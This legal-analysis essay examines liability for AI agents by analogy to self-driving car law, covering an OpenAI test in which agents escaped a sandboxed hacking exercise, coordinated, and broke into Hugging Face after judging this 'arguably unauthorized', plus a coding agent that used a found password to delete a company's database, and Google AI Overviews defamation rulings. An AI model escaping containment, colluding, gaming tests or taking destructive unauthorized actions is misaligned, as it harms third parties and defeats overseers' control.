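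The shared driving rules may be the hardest part to replace. Suppose a legislature copied the British definition, so that an agent commits an infraction whenever a person doing the same thing would commit an offence, assuming nothing can be proved about that person's state of mind. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, breaking into a computer is a crime only if the intruder knows the access is unauthorised, so an agent that broke into a company's systems would commit no infraction. The legislature could solve this by prohibiting agents from certain acts regardless of mental state, such as entering a system without permission. But much of the harm agents might do, such as deleting a payroll file, is usually not a crime when an employee does it by accident.

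The "careful and competent" human standard has a similar problem. Courts have some idea of what a careful bookkeeper or pharmacist does, but a general-purpose agent might do both jobs in one afternoon, along with tasks no person has ever done at that speed.

Much of the British Act could still apply to AI agents that don't drive. A legislature could require a named company to answer for each agent and a nominated person to answer for its safety information. It could stop companies from advertising an agent as needing no supervision when the instructions require someone to check its work. It could also adapt the rule on a person taking over from the vehicle. A bank employee who approves an agent's payments would then have a legal right to enough time to check each one, and the agent would have to hold the payment until the employee had done so. This would probably prevent more fraud than threatening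 the employee with punishment.

Even the offence of endangering road users has a plausible counterpart for AI agents. In England and Wales, someone who deliberately covers a stop sign and so causes a self-driving car to kill someone will face up to 14 years in prison. People can mislead an AI agent in much the same way by hiding instructions in a web page it is likely to read.

The duty to disclose would need more precise wording for AI agents than for cars. Under the British Act, information is relevant if it would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely the car is likely to travel. An agent that does many kinds of work has no such single measure, so a developer could honestly disagree with a regulator about what was relevant. It would be easier to enforce a duty to answer specific questions, such as whether the agent had ever entered a computer system without permission during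 testing.

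## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: looking for the driver of an AI agent

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing entered the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without permission. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to go there. After a car crash, police can usually establish who was driving. After this intrusion, it was easy to identify the company behind the agents but hard to say whether its role corresponded to the driver's or to someone else's. The answer affects who pays and whether anyone committed a crime.

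### What the agents did

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a test of hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to cut them off from the internet. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, which had weaker safeguards than the versions its customers use. Some of the tasks had no known solution. The agents escaped that environment, looked for answers elsewhere, and targeted Hugging Face because it held data related to the test.

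Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents made contact with one another anyway and about 700 joined the attack.

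The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering in its public models and datasets. The only customer content the agents reached was test solutions in five datasets, according to Elastic, a security company that summarised Hugging Face's later findings. Nobody was physically hurt, but Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists.

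| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet against the rules |
| 4 and 5 July | Agents cause an outage at OpenAI, which opens a security incident, fixes some weaknesses and later resumes testing |
| From 10 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 and 20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
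| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

### OpenAI as carmaker, driver and employer

OpenAI built and trained the model, much as a carmaker builds a car, but product liability applies to products that a company sells or otherwise puts on the market, and OpenAI had not done that with this model. A lawyer could still claim a design defect because, by OpenAI's own account, some of the trouble began in training, where agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat and earned rewards for it. But the intrusion was more like a prototype car crashing through the fence of a test track, and a court would mainly ask how the company had run the test.

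OpenAI is a closer match for the keeper in German traffic law than for the driver, because a keeper is responsible for a vehicle in operation without having to be at the wheel. Like a driver, OpenAI chose the task, started the agents and could stop them. But a driver also chooses the destination and can see the road. OpenAI had set the agents to work on practice software, and the agents chose Hugging Face themselves. OpenAI discovered what they had done ten days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

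OpenAI could also be compared to the driver's employer. In the 1850s, the London General Omnibus Company gave its drivers cards forbidding them to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled in front of a rival bus anyway and overturned it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the court held that the company could be liable despite its instructions, because the driver may have been doing the company's business, even if he did it badly. OpenAI's agents also used forbidden means to do a job they had been given.

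An employer is not liable if the employee was on "a frolic of his own", a phrase from an 1834 case about a cart that knocked down a pedestrian. The agents' conduct falls somewhere between doing the employer's work and going on a frolic. They were trying to pass OpenAI's test, but cheating made the test useless to OpenAI, and one agent noted that the group had drifted from the original task.

The employer comparison has a more basic problem. Employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit, so an employee must have committed one. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not an "agent" in its terms. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether the act would have been wrongful if a person had done it, which is how Britain defines a traffic infraction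 for a driverless car. American courts do not appear to have done this for AI agents yet.

### The agent as driver

"The agents were driving" is probably the most accurate description of the events. They picked the target and divided up the work. One reasoned that their actions were "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, but put finding the solution first. Others saw the same plan and refused to take part, and one called it "clearly unethical".

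If the law made the agents, of which there were about 700, responsible in place of OpenAI, Hugging Face would bear the whole loss, because an agent cannot pay it. Nor can an agent serve a sentence.

The refusals complicate the idea of one software driver in every car. Investigators thought any other Cruise taxi in the same position would probably have dragged the woman too. In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents running the same software behaved differently, partly depending on what other agents had told them. One stopped after concluding that the intrusion was wrong, then continued when another agent gave it the go-ahead. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed that weakness. OpenAI could still correct the shared model, but a regulator would have to test agents in groups to know whether the correction had worked.

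### PocketOS: four companies and one deleted database

Outside a developer's own tests, the deployer is usually a separate company and the most natural candidate for the driver. In April 2026, for example, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, was using Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude model. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran into a problem during a routine task, found a password in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and backups in about nine seconds. Railway, which hosted the data, reportedly recovered it later.

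The roles in a car accident fit these companies fairly well. PocketOS was the driver, Cursor the carmaker, Anthropic the engine supplier and Railway something like the garage owner. But each can argue that another was at fault. PocketOS left a powerful password where the agent could find it, Railway let one command delete the data together with its backups, and Cursor and Anthropic supplied a tool that took a drastic step without asking.

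These companies also had contracts, and business software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to roughly what the customer has paid. Because both sides were businesses and the loss was financial, PocketOS might have recovered very little even if it had proved that a supplier was careless. Its customers, the rental companies, might have had a contract claim against PocketOS but probably none against Anthropic.

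OpenAI had made the model, built the test and run it, so Hugging Face did not have to work out which of four companies was at fault. OpenAI also could not blame a careless customer the way Tesla blamed McGee.

### Could Hugging Face win a negligence claim?

Hugging Face does not appear to have sued OpenAI. If it did, it would have to prove the same things as the family in the California crash.

OpenAI would have trouble arguing that no intrusion was foreseeable. It was testing how well its agents could break into software, and it had deliberately reduced their safeguards. One of its teams had seen unauthorised internet access in May. OpenAI answers that it had tested the closed environment, that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, and that the leaders handling the July incident did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The last point is weaker in a civil case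 than it sounds, because the law generally treats what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company.

The Hand formula supports the same conclusion. Suppose that monitoring these tests would have cost $100,000 and removed a 1-in-10 chance of a $3 million intrusion. The expected loss would be $300,000, so skipping the monitoring would have been careless. The real cost may have been modest, since OpenAI already monitored many of its other training runs and most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This admission is damaging, but slightly less than it appears, because OpenAI had improved the system with hindsight by the time it made this estimate, and the July version might have missed something.

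Hugging Face could show causation fairly easily, since there would have been no intrusion without the test. OpenAI could reply that weaknesses in Hugging Face's own security contributed, and a jury might reduce the award, as it would for a careless pedestrian. But OpenAI could not argue, as companies with poor security often do after a hack, that the real cause was an outside criminal, because there wasn't one.

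The kind of loss may be the hardest part of the claim. Car crashes injure people and damage property, and negligence law developed around such harm. American courts generally refuse compensation when carelessness causes only financial loss. A driver whose crash blocks a bridge owes nothing to the shops that lose a day's trade. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers after a huge gas leak drove residents out of part of Los Angeles.

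Hugging Face has a better case than those businesses, because the agents entered its own machines, some of which it had to rebuild. But courts disagree about whether interfering with data counts as damage to property. Much of Hugging Face's loss was probably staff time and specialists' fees, which OpenAI would call purely financial.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law, lets a victim sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. But the access must have been intentional, and the CFAA expressly excludes suits over negligently designed software. Hugging Face may therefore be unable to recover its loss if OpenAI was merely careless, because a negligence claim might not cover that kind of loss and the CFAA doesn't cover carelessness.

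### Amazon v. Perplexity: who enters a site through an agent?

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided who "accesses" a website under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when an AI agent does the clicking. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals court decision on how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

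Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. When someone asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out, and in November 2025 Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant away from customers' accounts while the case continued.

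The appeals court lifted that order on 4 August. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that "whoever" means a person or a company. However advanced the assistant is, he wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore had to decide whether Perplexity had used the tool to access Amazon's computers. It held that Perplexity probably had not, because only the user's browser communicated with Amazon, which meant that the user had accessed them with the assistant's help.

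Smith gave two further reasons. The first was that courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, even in civil CFAA cases, because the same wording governs criminal and civil cases. The second was that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, ordinary shoppers who used the assistant might be guilty of helping it do so.

On this view the shopper is the driver and Perplexity is like the maker of a satnav, which sees where the car is and suggests the next turn. Amazon argued that this satnav also turns the wheel, because Perplexity's servers decide what to click. Perplexity itself had said that the assistant behaves like an efficient human shopper. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon's request for a rehearing. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes the group's complaint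 that the decision creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible. The court nevertheless left the decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The uncertainty exists partly because Smith deliberately decided very little. He left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does, and whether a company might control an agent so closely that the company itself enters the site.

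That second possibility matters for the Hugging Face intrusion, where OpenAI's agents did not go through a customer's browser to reach Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI was using its own tool, so if the user of an agent is the one who accesses a computer, OpenAI accessed the servers. But nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to go to Hugging Face, whereas Perplexity's customers had asked its assistant to go to Amazon. The decision helps identify who accessed the computers, but it doesn't help show that anyone did so intentionally.

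### Whose intention?

The usual CFAA offences all require some form of intent, so carelessness about whether an agent will escape is not enough. One part of the Act covers damage caused by accident, but only if the person intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation.

OpenAI's engineers intended to run a hacking test in a closed environment. There is no public evidence that any of them wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face or knew that they were doing so. Fortune (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the models had no malicious intent either, and quotes a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The lack of malice is relevant to how dangerous the agents were, but it would be a weak defence for a person, because the CFAA's basic access offence requires neither malice nor a wish to cause damage.

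The agents' own reasoning is the closest thing to a guilty mind in this case. If a human tester had written that an attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, a prosecutor would have shown the note to a jury. The tester's employer might also have been guilty through the tester. When an AI agent does the tester's work, there is no guilty employee, so prosecutors lose the usual way of convicting the company.

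Prosecutors could try to combine what different people at OpenAI knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals and ruled that the jury could add together what several employees knew. Courts have been much more reluctant to establish intent this way. Even if a jury combined what OpenAI's team saw in May with what its leaders knew in July, the company would have known that agents were escaping but not that they were about to enter Hugging Face. A law like Britain's on corporate manslaughter would not help either, because it applies only when somebody dies.

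This result makes some sense. Someone who sends an agent to break into a computer is guilty, just as they would be if they used any other hacking tool. OpenAI's staff didn't choose to break into anything, and criminal law usually reserves its harshest penalties for deliberate acts.

The defence should also get weaker with each incident. American courts treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI has called the intrusion a "warning shot". If it ran the same test again with the same weaknesses and without watching the agents, a prosecutor could argue that its leaders knew what would happen. A jury might then infer intent from that knowledge, although the two are not quite the same.

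### What the authorities did

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. The FBI declined to comment in July (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI or any of its employees.

Civil authorities have been more active. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had violated the state's consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In September, Senator Hawley opened an inquiry and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Recklessness has a legal meaning, but it would not be enough for a CFAA conviction.

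At least two lawsuits followed. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reported the first on 30 September. Its claim is that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The second is more serious because the plaintiff is the state of California. In that suit, which became public on 16 November, California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack, according to *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026).

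If California can prove that figure, OpenAI will have a much harder time arguing that it could not have foreseen the intrusion. Much depends, though, on what counts as losing control, because an agent that opens a forbidden web page is a much weaker warning than one that enters somebody else's server.

OpenAI has complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Drivers stopped for speeding often make a similar complaint, and it rarely gets them out of a ticket. In a negligence case, what other companies do is evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the question. In 1932, Learned Hand held tugboat owners at fault for not carrying working radios, although most other tugs didn't carry them either.

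### The Medicare breach and the duty to disclose

In June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

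The delay is a separate problem from the breach, just as a driver who leaves the scene of a crash commits an offence regardless of who caused it. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion one day after making the connection, while Australia waited about three months. Even a harmless breach needs quick reporting, because only the victim can check what an intruder touched, and it must first know that someone got in.

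The reporting duty in California's SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Neither intrusion seems to have hurt anyone, so both probably fall outside that part of the duty. An equivalent rule for drivers would let them hit an empty parked car and leave without reporting it.

The White House responded to the year's incidents with an order on disclosure. The Cruise case showed that governments can enforce a duty to disclose fairly easily. But a report comes after the break-in, so OpenAI could have fully obeyed a disclosure rule without preventing the intrusion at Hugging Face.

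Senators have gone further and proposed civil and criminal liability. The civil part could greatly help a victim like Hugging Face just by letting it recover the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion. The effect of the criminal part would depend on the mental state Congress requires. If it requires intent, the new offence would add little to the CFAA. If it requires recklessness, prosecutors would have to prove that the leaders who resumed testing after the outage knew of a serious risk, but OpenAI says they had not grasped what the agents were doing.

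Congress could instead use an objective standard like the one in California's vehicular manslaughter law. Jurors would then decide whether restarting the test without monitoring was a gross departure from what a reasonable developer would have done. Unlike jurors in a driving case, they would have to rely on experts, many of whom work for OpenAI or its competitors.

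## Google's AI summaries and the CrowdStrike outage: two ways harm grows with scale

Hugging Face was one company with a clear loss, and it noticed the intrusion within days. But many people use the same few AI products, so a fault, unlike a crash or a break-in, can hurt a great many people so slightly that hardly anyone sues, or hit so many customers at once that insurers struggle to cover the losses. Google's search summaries are a good example of the first problem. The best example of the second so far is an update to ordinary software, which the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024.

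### The Munich ruling

AI Overviews are short answers that Google's AI writes from web pages, shown above the ordinary search results. On 20 January 2026, somebody searched for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices, such as trapping customers in subscriptions and often changing its name. The AI had confused the publisher with other companies. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with those companies, and the first page, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher.

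The publisher and a subsidiary complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process the email and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar text still appeared on 10 February, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, and Google asked for more information two weeks later.

On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach. (Some commentators date the ruling to June, when it became widely known.)

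German courts are lenient with ordinary search engines, which have to act only after somebody reports an obvious violation. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, said in 2018 that people could not use the internet without search engines, and that their operators cannot check whether every page is lawful. The Munich court refused to treat AI Overviews the same way. An overview is a new text with its own wording and structure, and the one in this case contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. People can find things online without overviews, and Google can at least compare an overview with the pages behind it. The publisher also could not have sued the people who wrote those pages, because they had never made the false claims.

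Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can follow the links to check. This puts the user in the same position as a Level 2 driver, who must keep watching the road. The court answered with a rule from press law, under which a publisher is liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article corrects it. It added that AI overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every one. A court could say the same about any AI product whose main attraction is saving people work.

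The order did not depend on whether Google had been careless, because this form of German liability requires no fault (Pfitzer 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). In this respect it resembles a vehicle keeper's liability. But the publisher got only an order to stop. German law normally requires fault before a court awards damages for a false statement, so the ruling does not compensate the publisher for any customers the overview drove away.

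### The appeal and a contrary ruling in Berlin

Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* quotes a company statement describing the errors as "specific and narrow". There appears to be no decision on the appeal yet.

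Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company complained about AI-generated content on imitations of its scents. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, the court regarded the summaries as information from other websites, not as Google's own commercial communication. Grünecker leans towards the Berlin approach and warns that full liability for every generated answer could lead companies to suppress too much.

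The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the claims were different. The perfume company relied on trademark and unfair competition law, where it mattered whether Google was itself advertising. The Munich publisher complained about false statements that Google's AI had produced, so there was nobody else to sue.

In September a court in Aachen followed the Munich ruling in a case about AI Mode, a part of Google's search engine that writes longer answers. AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor, and Google had refused to act when he complained. According to Pfitzer, the court thought that Google could simply have entered the doctor's objections into its own AI and would have received the answer that the statements were false.

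The Federal Court of Justice may settle the question through a case from Hamm, where the appeal court based a similar duty on unfair competition law and allowed a further appeal, according to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026). It will not do so through the Munich case, because appeals over interim orders end one level below it.

### Does Google make 16,000 errors a second?

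In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that companies should be liable for what their AI writes, and estimates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second. He bases this on 5 trillion searches a year and a 10 percent error rate, which gives 500 billion errors a year, or about 15,900 a second. The arithmetic is right, but the estimate assumes that every search produces a summary, and many don't.

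Estimates of the real share of searches that show AI overviews vary widely. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found them on 51.5 percent of a representative set of real queries in December 2025. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found them on 13.7 percent of trending queries in March and April 2026. The tracking firms Semrush and Similarweb put the share at 48 and 43 percent in July, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). Pew Research Center found 18 percent in March 2025.

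| Estimate | Searches with an overview | Errors a second at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Schneier's assumption | 100% | 15,900 |
| Grossman and colleagues | 51.5% | 8,200 |
| Semrush | 48% | 7,600 |
| Similarweb | 43% | 6,800 |
| Pew Research Center | 18% | 2,900 |
| Xu and colleagues | 13.7% | 2,200 |

The two lowest estimates are probably too low for today. Pew's estimate is old, and overviews have become much more common since. Trending queries are unusual, and Grossman and colleagues also found overviews on only 8.1 percent of them. About 7,000 errors a second is therefore a better estimate than 16,000, if the error rate is right.

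But 10 percent may well overstate the error rate for ordinary searches. The figure comes from a test that the AI start-up Oumi ran for the New York Times, in which 91 percent of overviews were correct in February 2026, up from 85 percent the previous October. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that the test used hard questions, each of which had been answered wrongly by at least one AI model. Google says that some of the reference answers were wrong. Oumi also used another AI to mark the results, and that AI can make mistakes too.

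Xu and colleagues instead measured whether the pages an overview cites support its claims. They split overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages contradicted 4.1 percent of these and did not address another 7 percent. These percentages are not error rates per summary, because an unsupported claim can still be true and one summary usually contains several claims.

Most of the errors are harmless, such as an overview that gave the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum as 1987 instead of 1986. Ordinary websites contain mistakes too, and The Decoder points out that Oumi did not test whether people would have been better informed without the overviews. But if one error in a million damages somebody's health, finances or reputation, 7,000 errors a second would harm about 600 people a day.

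### Harms too small or too hidden for a lawsuit

Victims may sue over a small loss if they know about it and suing is cheap. Schneier gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline then refused to honour. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Few people would sue for much less.

Suppose an AI summary gives the wrong deadline for a tax form, and 100,000 people each pay a $40 late fee, for a total loss of $4 million. A check that would have caught the error costs $1 million, so under the Hand formula the company was careless to skip it. But almost nobody sues over $40, and many of the victims assume they misread the date. If 20 people claim, the company pays $800 and still saves nearly $1 million by skipping the check.

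In theory, a court could correct this by multiplying the damages. If only one in 5,000 victims files a claim, awarding each claimant 5,000 times their loss would make the company pay the full 4 million dollars. Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, have defended punitive damages on roughly this ground. But 20 people would each receive 200,000 dollars for a 40-dollar loss. The court would also need to know how many victims never claimed, which is especially hard when most of them don't know they were harmed.

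People in a car crash know at once that it has happened. The doctor in the Aachen case found out about the false conviction only because a colleague alerted him. Someone who loses a job offer because an employer read a false summary may never learn why. Even a victim who finds the summary may be unable to prove later what it said. Grossman and colleagues found that overviews changed more than ordinary results when they ran the same query twice. Pfitzer advises victims to take dated screenshots because proof is often impossible afterwards.

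### What collective actions and regulators can add

In a class action, one person sues on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, so 100,000 claims of 40 dollars become one claim of 4 million. This works best when a company did the same thing to everybody. American courts generally want the questions that claimants share to outweigh those that differ, but users of AI summaries may have seen different answers and relied on them to different degrees. A company's terms of service can also make customers give up class actions, which the US Supreme Court allowed in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Those terms would not bind someone like the doctor, who was only the subject of a false answer.

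A collective claim can fail when the harm is hidden, as in the British case *Lloyd v Google* (2021). A consumer campaigner sued on behalf of about 4 million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked in secret. The UK Supreme Court rejected the claim because he had not shown what each user had lost. European Union countries must now let approved consumer organisations sue for groups of consumers. This should help with cases like the wrong tax deadline, but not much with false statements about a doctor or a business.

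A regulator doesn't have to wait for a victim, as the Volkswagen case shows. For years the company sold diesel cars with software that kept emissions low during official tests and let them rise on the road. No asthma patient could have proved that a Volkswagen caused a particular attack. University researchers measured the cars' emissions in normal driving, and American regulators used the results to press the company until it admitted the deception in 2015. A class action then compensated the owners, who were easy to identify. People who had breathed the fumes received nothing directly, although Volkswagen had to pay for projects to reduce pollution.

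A regulator could test search summaries in much the same way. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 queries over 40 days without Google's help, and an agency could run more and also demand the company's complaint records. Having a government decide which answers are true in general would be uncomfortable. It would be safer to test subjects with clear official answers, such as tax deadlines and drug doses, and to punish companies that ignore complaints. A rule requiring Google to deal with an emailed complaint within a few days would have helped the Munich publisher.

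But regulators do not make lawsuits unnecessary. The Munich Regional Court I noted that the EU's AI Act gives a person in the publisher's position only the right to complain to an authority. An authority that is satisfied with Google's overall error rate may have little interest in one publisher's complaint.

### One faulty file on 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of hacking. It runs in the deepest layer of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. Early on 19 July 2024, the company sent its Windows customers a small file describing new kinds of attack to look for. The file contained 21 fields, but the software on the computers was built to handle 20. As a result, the software tried to read memory it should not have accessed, and the computers crashed.

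CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had crashed could no longer start normally, so staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. The affected devices included machines at hospitals, banks and airlines, because such organisations are especially likely to pay for good security software.

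The insurance analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of that. CyberCube, another analytics firm, put insured losses worldwide at between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Policies for this kind of interruption often pay nothing for the first several hours, and some companies had no cover for failures not caused by an attack.

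CrowdStrike had sent all these computers the same file at nearly the same time. If it had sent the file to 1 percent of them first, about 85,000 would have crashed before anyone noticed. A staged release like this greatly reduces how many customers a fault reaches, though it doesn't make the fault less likely. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for these files after the outage. An AI developer can also release a new model in stages, but this works less well for a fault that takes weeks to show, like the school bus error in Waymo's software.

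### Delta's lawsuit and the limit in the contract

CrowdStrike's standard terms limited its liability to roughly what the customer had paid. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, estimated its loss at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract with Delta capped any liability in the single-digit millions.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. It alleged gross negligence, partly because contractual limits on liability generally don't cover gross negligence in Georgia. Delta says CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the file on a single computer. Delta also says it had turned off automatic updates and received this one anyway, so it added a claim for computer trespass. CrowdStrike blames Delta's own systems for the long delay, since other airlines that used the same software recovered much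 faster.

In May 2025 the judge let both claims go ahead, along with part of a fraud claim. The judge decided only that Delta's allegations would be enough if Delta could prove them. The case does not appear to have gone to trial or settled since.

Passengers have had a harder time. Some sued CrowdStrike, but a federal judge in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025 because the law that deregulated American airlines overrode their claims. Some of the refund claims that passengers brought against Delta survived. The error therefore led to one very large claim that a company could afford to pursue and a huge number of small ones that mostly depended on somebody organising a group lawsuit.

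Without the limits in its contracts, CrowdStrike might have owed far more than it could comfortably pay. The 5.4 billion dollars in losses that Parametrix estimated was more than CrowdStrike's annual revenue. A supplier facing such claims would have to charge much higher prices or buy a great deal of insurance, and the insurer would then carry the same correlated losses.

### Why motor insurers need independent losses

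The example of a million drivers in the first section compared independent losses with losses that all happen together. Most real cases fall in between, and even a very small correlation can ruin an insurer's calculations.

Suppose an insurer has N = 1,000,000 policies. Each has a probability p = 0.001 of a loss in a given year, and each loss costs L = $50,000. The expected total is N × p × L = $50 million, or $50 per policy. The insurer also needs to know how far actual claims are likely to differ from that total. The usual measure is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

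Each policy by itself contributes p(1−p)L² to the variance. If the losses are independent, the insurer simply adds up N of these. If they are not, every policy also contributes a little through its connection with each of the other N−1 policies. Let r be the correlation between any two policies, which is 0 if their losses are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together. The total is then

variance = N p(1−p) L² [1 + (N−1) r].

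| Correlation r | Standard deviation | Compared with expected claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | $1.6 million | 3% |
| 0.001 | $50 million | 100% |
| 1 (all fail together) | $1.6 billion | 3,160% |

Even a correlation of 0.001 between policyholders' losses matters when an insurer has many policies. At that correlation, if one policyholder has a loss, the chance that a particular other policyholder has one rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000. Each pair of policyholders adds only a little to the variance of total losses, but a million policies make about 500 billion pairs.

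Selling more policies makes an insurer's total claims more predictable only if the losses are independent. If the losses are uncorrelated, selling 10 million policies reduces the standard deviation from 3 percent of expected claims to 1 percent. But a correlation of 0.001 keeps it at about 100 percent, however many policies the insurer sells.

Insurers may not be able to detect the problem from past claims. A correlation of about 0.001 could arise if an insurer had 857 claims in an ordinary year, but a shared fault raised the number to 8,000 in one year out of 50, on average. Each bad year would cost 400 million dollars, eight times the average. An insurer with 20 years of records would have about a two-in-three chance of never having seen a bad year, in which case its losses would look independent. Insurers have far less than 20 years of records for AI agents.

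Motor losses are not fully independent either. An icy week causes crashes across a whole region, and inflation raises the cost of every repair. But insurers know roughly how bad winters get, and they buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against the worst ones. A fleet of cars that all run the same driving software adds a shared cause that is much harder to predict. Many AI products may have the same problem, because they depend on a few developers' models. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, warn that a fault in a single model could cause a great many applications to fail.

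### How insurers treat AI

Most business insurance policies did not mention AI until recently, so insurers could have to cover AI losses they had never charged for. In 2025 some began to exclude these losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use in general liability policies from January 2026. For policies covering directors and professional mistakes, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that would rule out almost any claim connected with a company's use of AI.

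In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars caused by one company's AI, but could not afford a mistake by an AI supplier that led to thousands of claims at once.

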